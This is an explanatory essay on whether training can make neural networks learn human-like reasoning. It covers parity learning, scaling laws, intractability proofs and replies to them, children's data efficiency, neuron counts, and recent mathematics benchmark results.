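A network may be able to represent a way of reasoning but never learn it, because training tends to find solutions it can reach by gradual improvement. In his 2015 post, Sutskever therefore required a model to be both "powerful", meaning that some setting of its weights solves the problem, and "trainable".

### The parity experiment

Sutskever also described a case where training failed. The parity of a row of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. He managed to train a network to compute parity for 25 bits and for 29, but never for 31.

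Representing the solution is easy. If s is the number of 1s, the following sum is 1 when s is odd and 0 when s is even:

ReLU(s) − 2ReLU(s − 1) + 2ReLU(s − 2) − 2ReLU(s − 3) + …

For example, s = 3 gives 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. Each term takes one neuron, so 31 hidden neurons can compute the parity of 31 bits.

Parity is hard to learn because it gives training almost nothing to start from. Someone who knows 30 of the 31 bits still has only a 50% chance of guessing the answer, so a network that handles most of the bits correctly does no better than one that ignores them all. Sutskever hypothesized that a network first uses some hidden units to detect the most obvious correlations in its data, which lets it notice subtler ones, but parity has no obvious correlations. He said he wasn't claiming that longer parities are impossible to learn, and wondered whether larger initial weights would have helped.

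A different method can learn parity easily if it assumes that the answer is the parity of some unknown subset of the 31 bits. Each example then gives one equation about which bits belong to the subset, and ordinary algebra can usually find the subset from a few dozen examples. The method works because this assumption, which researchers call an inductive bias, is correct.

Showing the working also helps. If the training data include the running parity after each bit, the network only has to learn the exclusive-or of two bits and repeat it. Wies, Levine and Shashua proved in 2022 that networks can learn parity efficiently from intermediate results like these. Human writing contains a lot of working, including proofs and worked examples, so reasoning may be easier to learn from text than parity is from bare answers. But writers skip the steps they find obvious, and a network has to fill those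 in.

Many objections to language models concern this gap between what a network can represent and what it can learn. Yann LeCun, for example, argues that human-level language requires a world model, an internal model of how things behave, and that language models lack one. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) treats LeCun's objection as a claim about learning, because a large enough network could presumably represent a world model, and the question is whether training on text would produce one.

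Training also has to find weights that work on new problems. Sutskever cited a 1984 result by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. Roughly, if a learner chooses among M possible functions, its error on the training examples will be close to its error on new ones from the same source once the number of training examples exceeds a small multiple of the logarithm of M. A network with N 4-bit weights can take 2^(4N) forms, so it needs a small multiple of 4N examples. For GPT-3, 4N is 700 billion, but it trained on only 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 still did well on new text, so Valiant's result can't fully explain its success.

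### Scaling laws

Researchers measure a language model's error by its loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A model that always gives the next token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits, or 2.08 nats.

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that loss falls very regularly as models grow. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes the fit for GPT-3 and its smaller versions:

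L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 1.73. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.048), or 0.895, which lowers it to 1.55. Halving the loss would take about 1.9 million times as much compute.

By this formula, enough compute would reduce the loss to almost nothing. That can't be right, because some text is unpredictable. No model can know which telephone number a stranger is about to write. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with a floor and separate terms for the number of weights, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

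L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Their values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with GPT-3's 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, the size term is 0.06 and the data term is 0.25, so the shortage of data costs about four times as much as the shortage of weights. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D. A developer could spend the same amount on 50 billion weights and 1.05 trillion tokens, and the predicted loss would fall from 2.00 to 1.96. (These losses aren't comparable with the 1.73 above, because the two teams used different text.)

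The floor is hard to measure because no model has reached it. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024 to data reconstructed from the DeepMind paper and estimated the floor at 1.82 instead of 1.69. Muennighoff and colleagues extended the formula in 2023 to cover repeated data, and found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text.

### Laws for reinforcement learning and thinking time

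These formulas cover only learning to predict text. Developers now also spend large amounts of compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The usual measure is the share of problems solved, which can't exceed 100%, so a formula that keeps rising wouldn't fit. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used an S-shaped curve:

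R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the curve is. If a model starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60% and B is 1, it scores 40% at C_mid, 56% with ten times that compute, and 59.6% with a hundred times. More compute alone will not take it past 60%. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in their experiments and found that some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, while many others only affected how quickly the model approached it.

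Reinforcement learning can run into the same difficulty as learning parity. Training can reinforce a correct solution that a model finds once in 1,000 attempts. But if the model would succeed only once in a trillion attempts, training will probably never produce a success to reinforce, unless training on easier problems first raises the model's success rate on harder ones.

Developers can also use more compute for each answer. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it reported that each tenfold increase in the compute used to answer added roughly the same number of points to the model's score on a mathematics competition. It reported the same pattern for the compute used in reinforcement learning. Gains can't continue at this rate indefinitely, because scores can't exceed 100%.

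Making many attempts is a simpler use of the same compute. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance. Brown and colleagues found in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) that one model solved 15.9% of a set of software problems with a single attempt and 56% with 250. Something still has to pick out the correct attempt, and more attempts don't help if p is zero.

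### Does better prediction require reasoning?

Even a perfect scaling law would not show what a model learns as its loss falls. Branwen argues in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that only reasoning can remove the last errors. A model could instead memorise the answers, which is easier at first. Storing tens of thousands of sums may take no more room than storing an algorithm for addition. But there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so with enough varied examples, memorising takes far more room than learning to add.

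Branwen gives some evidence for this from video games. Networks trained on hundreds of levels of a game learned to solve those levels individually and got worse at others. With thousands of levels, they began to succeed at levels they had never seen.

He himself had doubted whether this would happen at any realistic scale. Computer scientists already knew of algorithms that could solve every problem in theory but would need computers bigger than the universe, and predicting text might have been another such method. Models might have needed to be 100 orders of magnitude larger, or abstract thought might have required a different architecture. He regarded GPT-3's success as evidence that these fears were mistaken, although the model still fell short of humans at many tasks.

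Part of his case depends on comparing losses in different units. He writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. But the 3.3 is in bits per token, because he calculated it as the base-2 logarithm of 10, the number of equally likely options that would leave a reader as uncertain as GPT-2 was. OpenAI's scaling laws use nats per token, and the human figure of 0.7 is in bits per character. The table converts all three, assuming an average of four characters per token.

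| | Nats per token | Bits per token | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.30 | 3.32 | 0.83 |
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | 2.50 | 0.62 |
| People | 1.94 | 2.80 | 0.70 |

So GPT-3's loss was about 25% lower than GPT-2's, rather than 50%. It also seems to have been about as low as a person's, whereas Branwen estimated from other benchmarks that GPT-3 had about twice a person's error and would need 2.2 million times as much compute to match a person. The three figures come from different texts, and estimates for people range from 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, so the comparison in the table is only rough. But in 2022, Shlegeris and colleagues compared people and language models directly by asking both to predict the next token of the same web text, and people did worse than even fairly small models.

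This weakens one version of the argument from text prediction. GPT-3 could match people's average loss and still get only about 9% of five-digit additions right, though Branwen blames part of this on how GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens. Because the loss is an average, a model can make up for bad reasoning by predicting names, phrases and facts better than people do. Branwen's stronger version requires the model to predict as well as a person on every string, including each line of a new proof. A model that did this would have to match people's performance at reasoning, but we couldn't tell from its average loss whether it met this requirement.

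### Why loss doesn't show which abilities will appear

Most text requires little reasoning, so reasoning has little effect on the average loss. In Branwen's example, "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things like ice cream", any reader notices the mistake, but it is only one letter. Branwen estimates that a model that always got such pronouns right would improve on one that guessed by less than 0.02 bits per character. Forgetting that a character has died adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit to the loss. A small fall in loss could therefore come from learning to follow a plot or from learning more surnames.

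An ability can also appear suddenly while the underlying skill improves smoothly. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a calculation right to reach the correct answer. At 90% accuracy per step, it succeeds 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), and at 99%, 82% of the time. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps in ability come from scoring answers as entirely right or entirely wrong, and disappear under scores that give partial credit. But the all-or-nothing score is still the relevant measure for someone who needs a correct proof.

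Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted where GPT-3's abilities would appear. Forecasts have improved a little since then. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, according to its technical report on the model (2023). It also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, but reported that some abilities were still hard to predict. Forecasting an ability this way also requires a test for it and smaller models that already have some success on that test, so the method is least useful for abilities that no model has yet shown.

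### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Experiments can show that training has found some kinds of reasoning, but not that it will find the rest. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that training can't find the rest in any practical amount of time. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so they don't dispute step 2.

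They imagine an engineer who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution 𝒟. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours that people might display in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. If there are ten possible replies and two are human-like, a random guess succeeds 20% of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better. The margin over chance, ε(n), can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The method can fail most of the time, provided its chance of success also shrinks no faster than some fixed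 power of 1/n.

The proof depends on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives examples that pair a string of bits with a single bit. It knows that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most a given size predicts the single bit perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable, meaning that no method can always do it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. (Like most results of this type, it relies on a widely believed but unproven assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly.)

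van Rooij and colleagues then argue as follows:

1. Suppose a fast method exists for the engineer's problem.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and each single bit as a behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, the method will very probably have found one that beats chance. If none exists, no program will have beaten chance noticeably.
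5. So the method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible.
6. So no fast method exists for the engineer's problem.

They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that gets an enormous number of situations wrong. They say that if a system seems human-like, its makers have not tested it critically enough.

### Guerzhoy's reply

The mistake is in step 2. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Guerzhoy points out that a method for learning human behaviour only has to work on human behaviour. The proof applies the method to examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which may look nothing like human behaviour. A method could therefore succeed on human behaviour and fail on these examples without contradiction.

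He shows that the proof would also rule out learning tasks that computers can learn easily. Every step still holds if "human behaviour" is replaced with "whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255". Van Rooij and colleagues actually proved that no fast method can learn every distribution from which a computer can quickly draw examples. Computer scientists have known since Valiant's work in the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute but not to learn.

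Human behaviour is much more orderly than that. Chess players make legal moves, for example, and people rarely produce random strings. van Rooij and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the real difficulty, because they gave the engineer perfect data and a very low target. But they also made her task harder by requiring her method to work on every such distribution, so the bound doesn't follow.

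Someone could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can follow any algorithm, which would make some of their behaviour as hard to learn as anything in Perfect-vs-Chance. A patient person can encrypt a message by hand, for instance. Guerzhoy answers that people do long calculations on paper, and that the learning problem may become much easier if the data include what they write, and may no longer be interesting if the data leave it out. People can learn to reason even though nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key.

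Results about the hardest cases have been a poor guide to how well neural networks work in practice. Sutskever noted that finding the best network with only three hidden units is intractable for some families of data, yet ordinary training works on the problems people care about. Learning to reason could still be hard. Guerzhoy says explicitly that he hasn't shown human behaviour to be learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable.

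### Would the proof rule out children?

Children see how people respond to situations and learn to respond similarly, using much less text than a language model needs. If human behaviour were intractable to learn by any method, children couldn't learn it, at least in situations as complex as those the theorem is supposed to cover.

A child may be able to learn human behaviour because evolution has given her a head start, a brain suited to the task. But van Rooij and colleagues allow the engineer any method, including one with a similar head start. If the child's head start makes human behaviour learnable, their claim that no method can learn it is false. They would have to make the weaker claim that engineers can't find a suitable head start in any reasonable time. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it is about learning from examples with whatever method the engineer already has.

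Guerzhoy extends the argument to evolution. Ordinary physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is computationally intractable, he argues, either the standard assumptions about intractability are wrong or an extraordinarily unlikely event happened here. He thinks doubting the assumptions is more reasonable.

Intractability describes how the work grows as a problem gets larger, so a particular case can still be manageable. A search that takes 2ⁿ steps is hopeless for n = 300, but for n = 40 it takes about a trillion steps, which an ordinary computer can finish in minutes. Evolution also had billions of years and vast numbers of organisms, and it didn't have to reproduce a pattern of behaviour fixed in advance. Evolution's success in producing human reasoning is therefore compatible with the standard assumptions, and it doesn't show that a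 developer could carry out the same search.

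## How much experience people need, and what evolution supplied

People learn to reason from far less language than large models are trained on. In *Hostages* (2026), the mathematician Mordecki estimates that a person meets 100 million to a billion words by adulthood, while the largest models train on about ten trillion words or tokens, 10,000 to 100,000 times as much. Mordecki calls such comparisons crude. The larger ratio is probably more accurate, because to reach a billion words by age 18, someone awake for 14 hours a day would have to hear or read about 180 words a minute without a pause. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) uses an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year, or 36 to 126 million by age 18.

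The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 gives an idea of how much this difference affects a standard language model. With ten trillion tokens, the limited data adds 0.09 nats to the loss. With 100 million words, or about 133 million tokens, it adds 2.2 nats, which is more than the formula's floor of 1.69. They didn't fit the formula to such small amounts of data, so 2.2 is only a rough guide.

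If people need so little language, something else must contribute to their abilities. It could be other kinds of experience, a better way of learning, or a head start from evolution. Developers could supply some of these more easily than others.

### Experience other than words

Children also see, hear, touch and move. LeCun has argued that a four-year-old has already taken in more data than the biggest language models. In one version of his estimate, the child has been awake for 16,000 hours, and each of the 2 million fibres in her optic nerves carries about one byte a second. That gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes, while a language model's ten trillion tokens of training text, at two bytes each, come to 2 × 10¹³ bytes.

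Counting bytes probably exaggerates what sight contributes, because most of what the eye sends is nearly the same as what it sent a moment earlier. More importantly, people born blind learn to talk and reason without any of it, which shows that human reasoning doesn't require a huge quantity of visual data. Some contact with the world may still be necessary, since blind people can touch, hear and act.

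Another reply is that models learn much more than people do. Some of the ten trillion tokens teach a model organic chemistry, case law and the plots of obscure novels, which nobody needs to know to reason. A fairer comparison would measure how much data each learner needs to acquire the same skill. Grammar is a good skill to test because nearly every child masters it and it requires few facts.

### Training on a child's share of text

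The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, makes roughly this comparison. Researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The larger figure is about how many words a person might encounter in their first 13 years, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*. The 2026 edition adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

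The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The label on the bottles is torn" and "The label on the bottles are torn". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared leading entries and related models. The best scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%, and their pooled judgements score 96%.

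The remaining gap on this test is small, and more text does little to close it. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-weight Llama model that Meta had trained on trillions of tokens.

Models do worse on harder tests. A child can turn "The girl who is tired can swim" into "Can the girl who is tired swim?" The simpler rule of moving the first verb like "is" or "can" to the front would produce "Is the girl who tired can swim?" On tests of question formation, models trained on under 100 million words barely beat guessing. Children reach adult-like grammar by about five, when they have heard around 50 million words.

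Two results from the third challenge matter more for reasoning. The entries scored below 60% on a test of basic world knowledge, where guessing gives 50%. The organisers also considered using prompts instead of extra training for some tests, but concluded that models trained on so little text couldn't reliably learn from a prompt. They cite research suggesting that the attention heads this requires develop only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That threshold may be due more to training on ordinary text than to a fixed requirement, since Lake and Baroni's small transformer learned to use examples in its input by training on constantly changing tasks.

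These word budgets can also understate how much text a model processes. A model that makes ten passes over 100 million words processes a billion, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The organisers defended repeated passes by arguing that people can keep learning from their memories. Bazin and colleagues reply that this is a large assumption about how children acquire grammar. They also found that one small model did no better when trained on transcripts of conversations with children than when trained on Wikipedia, which suggests that models and children don't extract the same things from language.

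Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that children hear too little to work out grammar without inborn constraints specific to language. Bazin and colleagues dispute some researchers' claim that language models have refuted him, because models still need far more text than a person encounters to do consistently well on tests of grammar. But they also say the models' failure on less text doesn't prove Chomsky right, since a better general learning method might succeed.

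The competition offers some evidence that better methods exist. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the first winners beat Llama 2, which was trained on vastly more text, on the challenge's own evaluation. In the second year, scores rose with the compute used for training, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024). In the third year, the organisers limited the number of passes through the training data. That relationship then largely disappeared in the text-only tracks, and the best new entries changed the architecture or the training objective.

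Other kinds of experience haven't helped yet. No entry in the second year beat the organisers' baselines for learning from text and images together, and the only entry in the third year also fell short of them. Charpentier and colleagues think the ready-made image data they supplied may be part of the reason. They also introduced a track in which a larger model gave the learner feedback, a little like a parent, but models in that track generally did worse than those just trained on 100 million words.

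### A camera on a child's head

Recording a child's experience is a more direct way to study it. In 2024 Vong and colleagues trained a network on 60 hours of video from a camera worn by one child, and on the words spoken nearby. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) extended the work to three children and seven times as much transcribed speech.

*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on 2,441 hours of recordings from 48 children, about seven months of one child's waking life. The network learned to give a high matching score to a video frame and the words spoken at that moment, and a low score to frames and words that didn't occur together. If "ball" is often said while a ball is in view, the network gradually links the two. The researchers then gave the network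 a word and four photographs it had never seen, and it had to pick the photograph that matched the word.

It succeeded 81.6% of the time, but only with a vision system trained on 1.7 billion images from the internet. With a vision system trained only on the children's videos, it did much worse, though still better than the 25% expected from guessing. Both vision systems could sort the test photographs into categories almost perfectly, but their performance differed when they had to find the relevant object in a cluttered living room.

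Children may therefore begin learning words with better vision than this kind of training produces. Frank and colleagues say that good visual representations could be learned or partly inherited. They also found that one-year-olds understand few of the test words, despite having had more hours of experience than the network, but then improve very rapidly in their second year. The network improves more evenly as it gets more data. Better memory, attention and understanding of what other people mean could all contribute to children's rapid progress.

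Besides inheritance, a different training task can improve the vision a network learns from such videos. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) tried one on recordings from the same project. Their network gets one frame and a tenth of another from less than half a second later, and has to fill in the rest of the second frame. It can do this only by using the first frame to work out what things look like and the visible part of the second to work out how they have moved. To find the edges of a cup, the researchers shift a small patch of it and see what else the network predicts will move.

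After training on 868 hours of video, or about three months of waking experience, this network rivalled several systems that had learned from human labels. It could tell which of two points was farther away over 90% of the time, and it was nearly perfect at predicting simple events, such as what happens to an object when a hand moves the one beneath it. Training on 132 hours from a single child worked almost as well. The tests didn't cover longer events, such as remembering a toy that has gone out of sight, and they fell far short of testing reasoning. But the results show that a different method can greatly reduce how much visual experience a network needs.

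### The genomic bottleneck

Evolution can give a child a head start only through what she inherits, mainly her genome. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed out that a genome can specify only a small part of a brain's wiring, and called this limit the genomic bottleneck.

The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries two bits, which makes 6.2 billion bits in total, or about 0.8 gigabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. Storing one bit for each, to record whether it is strong or weak, would take 12.5 terabytes, or 16,000 times as much as the genome holds. Recording which of 86 billion neurons each synapse connects to would take about 36 bits per synapse, or 450 terabytes, nearly 600,000 times as much as the genome holds. The genome also has to describe the rest of the body.

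A small animal's genome can be large enough to specify every connection in its nervous system. The roundworm *C. elegans* has a genome of about 25 megabytes, while a list of its roughly 7,000 synapses would take only about 7 kilobytes.

One short rule in the human genome, such as "cells of this type connect to nearby cells of that type", can produce billions of connections. The genome can also specify drives such as hunger, curiosity and an interest in faces, how synapses change with experience, and when each brain region matures. It cannot hold a separate value for every synapse, so children can't inherit the connections their parents formed by learning.

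That doesn't rule out inborn skills. A foal can walk within hours of birth, and spiders spin webs without being taught. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Zador and his colleagues showed how this might work by compressing the weights of artificial neural networks by several orders of magnitude. Networks rebuilt from the compressed weights could perform almost as well as fully trained ones before any further training. So a skill can be inborn if the connections behind it follow a pattern compact enough to fit in the genome. Nobody knows how much of human reasoning meets that condition.

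Aw and colleagues distinguish innate learning machinery, such as an architecture or a learning rule, from innate content, such as the concept of an object. The genomic bottleneck leaves plenty of room for machinery but restricts content. Machinery that fits in less than a gigabyte is small enough for developers to write down, but they still have to find the right machinery, which took evolution hundreds of millions of years.

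### Is pretraining like evolution or like a childhood?

The data gap depends on what one compares with a child's experience. Researchers disagree about whether pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text, corresponds to a person's lifetime or to the evolution that came before.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, described pretraining as "crappy evolution" in an October 2025 interview. He meant that it is a practical way to reach a starting point from which a model can learn in other ways. Evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, while a language model starts with random weights. On this view, comparing a model's ten trillion training tokens with a child's 100 million words is unfair because it leaves out evolution. It would be fairer to compare the child's learning with what a model learns after pretraining, including from examples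 in its prompt.

Others, including the AI researcher Quintin Pope, have argued that evolution corresponds to the work of AI researchers. They argue that evolution shaped the brain's architecture, learning rules and drives, much as researchers choose a model's architecture and training method. On this view, pretraining corresponds to learning within a lifetime, because both change the connections after the design is set.

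The genomic bottleneck supports this second view. At two bytes per weight, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, about 450 times as much as the genome. Pretraining also fills a model with particular facts, such as the capital of France, that no baby inherits. But pretraining produces general abilities too, including the ability to learn from a few examples, and evolution may have given people some of those. Neither analogy fits the whole process, so there is no single correct figure for how much less efficient models are. (Forecasters who estimate AI timelines from evolution's compute have to take a position on this.)

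Sutskever argued in his November 2025 interview that evolution might explain why people see and move so well, since their ancestors had done both for a very long time. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people specifically for them, yet people still learn them from modest amounts of data. He suggested that people may therefore have a better way of learning.

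His argument counts against the idea that evolution supplied knowledge of each skill, but less strongly against the idea that it supplied more general preparation. Werbos and Wack (2026) note in *Beyond scaling* that the Sumerians invented writing only around 3200 BCE, and refer to the theory that reading takes over brain circuits that evolved for other purposes. Algebra might similarly draw on inherited abilities to track objects, quantities and positions. Evolution could also have supplied a better general learning method, so the two explanations overlap.

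### More neurons

If evolution supplied the design of the human brain, it matters how much evolution had to change an ape's brain to produce it. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) argues that the main difference between the two is the number of neurons.

Herculano-Houzel and a colleague developed a method of counting brain cells that gave a figure of 86 billion neurons for the human brain. It breaks brain tissue down into a uniform suspension, so that researchers can count the cells in a sample and multiply. Textbooks used to say 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glial cells, but none of the senior neuroscientists Herculano-Houzel asked could name a source for these numbers. The figure of 86 billion is about what one would expect in a primate brain of that size. *Econeurobiology and brain development in children* gives about 30 billion neurons for a gorilla. *Brain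 scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain also fits the primate pattern in how it divides its neurons between the cortex and the rest of the brain, and is remarkable only in its total number of neurons.

Neuron counts explain some differences between species that brain size doesn't. A capybara has a 75-gram brain and a capuchin monkey a 52-gram brain, yet the monkey behaves far more flexibly. Neurons become less densely packed as brains get larger in rodents, but less so in primates. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's and has about 257 billion neurons, according to a 2014 count. But 98% of them are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. The elephant's cortex has only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the human cortex.

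Birds pack their neurons even more tightly. Olkowicz and colleagues found in 2016 that a macaw has about 1.9 billion neurons in the part of its brain that corresponds to the cortex. A macaque has 1.7 billion in its cortex, although its whole brain is about four times as heavy. Scott Alexander's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* cites clever birds such as crows and parrots as the clearest evidence that neuron count predicts intelligence better than brain size does. Alexander compares this to AI models, which also tend to improve as they get larger.

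Whales complicate the link between cortical neuron count and intelligence. Werbos and Wack cite a count of 37 billion neurons in a pilot whale's neocortex, more than twice the human figure. Pilot whales may be cleverer than anyone has been able to show, or the count may be too high. If neither is true, having many cortical neurons isn't enough for human-level intelligence. Among people, brain size is a weak guide to intelligence. A 2015 review of many studies found a correlation of about 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, so differences in brain volume account for only about 6% of the variation in IQ.

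### What a count can't detect

Counting neurons by breaking a brain down into a suspension of cells destroys its wiring. If a few mutations had given human neurons a much better learning rule, or connected two regions in a useful new way, the count would be the same. So the finding that people have an ordinary number of neurons for the size of their brains doesn't show that they have an ordinary primate's algorithm.

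Brain wiring does change with size. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* compared brain scans from 14 primate species whose brains varied 350-fold in size. Larger brains had proportionally fewer long-range connections, so signals between distant regions had to take longer routes, and neighbouring regions formed tighter clusters. But these changes followed regular trends across the species, so an increase in size alone could produce them, without a new design.

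Werbos and Wack make the stronger claim that brains reached higher levels of intelligence by reorganising. They propose four levels (rodent, primate, human and whale), each with its own way of sending feedback signals through the brain. Their best evidence that people differ from other primates concerns ion channels, the pores that control a neuron's electrical activity. In nine of ten mammal species, larger neurons compensate for their size by having more channels per area of membrane. Human neurons don't, which may save energy for long-range connections.

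The ion-channel finding is an exception to the idea that a human brain is just a larger monkey brain, but it doesn't establish that this difference made people better at reasoning. The four levels also depend on the still-disputed theory that the brain runs something like backpropagation. Werbos and Wack admit that nobody has recorded a whale's brain activity during complex behaviour.

The genetic evidence is compatible with either scaling or a change in how brain cells connect or learn. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the human brain's size mainly to fast growth that continues from the womb into infancy, which evolution achieved by adjusting a few regulators. This resembles scaling, but a few small genetic changes can also alter how cells connect or learn.

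### Language and culture

The difference between what people and chimpanzees achieve has also grown enormously without a matching change in the brain. Modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and for most of that time they had no writing, algebra or science. Werbos and Wack describe such skills as an "overlay" on a brain that has changed little. They point out that average IQ scores rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century, far too quickly for genetic change to explain.

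Language may supply some methods of reasoning too. Werbos and Wack mention Ildefonso, a deaf man who learned his first language in his late twenties. He could already plan, but he could reason about abstract relations only once he had language. This is a single case, and he also gained friends, schooling and new experiences along with language.

In 2007, Herrmann and colleagues compared young children with chimpanzees and orangutans. At two and a half, the children were about as good as the chimpanzees at problems involving space, quantities and causes, but much better at learning from what somebody else did. If that result generalises, the most important thing people inherit may be an ability to learn from one another, which lets each generation start with the discoveries of the last.

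Culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees that grow up in human homes don't acquire human language. Something in the human brain must enable people to absorb a culture. It could be the extra neurons, a specific change in wiring or a stronger drive to imitate, and the existing evidence isn't enough to tell which. People have more neurons than any other primate, but they also have a longer childhood than other apes, which gives them more time to learn.

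### Consequences for larger networks

The neuron counts weaken the objection to scaling that a jump in intelligence must require a completely new design. Evolution may have greatly increased intelligence by enlarging an existing design. But that design was a primate's, and evolution had already been improving it for a very long time. This fits the weak form of the scaling hypothesis, in which researchers must first find the right algorithms, at least as well as the strong form. The elephant and the pilot whale also show that the benefit of extra neurons depends on where they are and how they connect.

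Neuron counts also can't be used to work out how large an artificial network has to be. The human brain has about three times as many neurons as a gorilla's, but nothing suggests that tripling a language model's weights would have a similar effect. Scaling laws measure the benefit of extra weights directly, so they are better evidence about transformers than any comparison between animals.

The evidence about culture has a more practical consequence for step 5, which is that a model can train on much of what people know about how to reason, because it is already in writing, without repeating the history that produced it. A pupil learns long division from a teacher, and a model can learn it from thousands of worked examples. The people who invented long division had no such examples, so a model that could only reuse written methods could learn it as a pupil does but could not have invented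 it.

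## What current systems can do, and whether they do it as brains do

Mathematics is a good test of whether a model can go beyond the methods in its training text, because a problem can be new and still have a clearly right or wrong answer. In 2021, OpenAI tested a model on school-level arithmetic word problems. It scored 55%, and a group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. By late 2026, OpenAI was claiming proofs of results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

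### From school problems to open ones

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Mathematicians wrote its hardest set, Tier 4, to be as difficult as research. The best model scored about 5% when the set came out in July 2025.

| Model | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, highest effort setting | 17% | original |
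| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | original |
| GPT-5.5 | about 75% | corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | corrected |

The first three scores come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* and the next two from its *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch released the corrected set in June 2026 to fix errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the two halves of the table aren't strictly comparable. In September, Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

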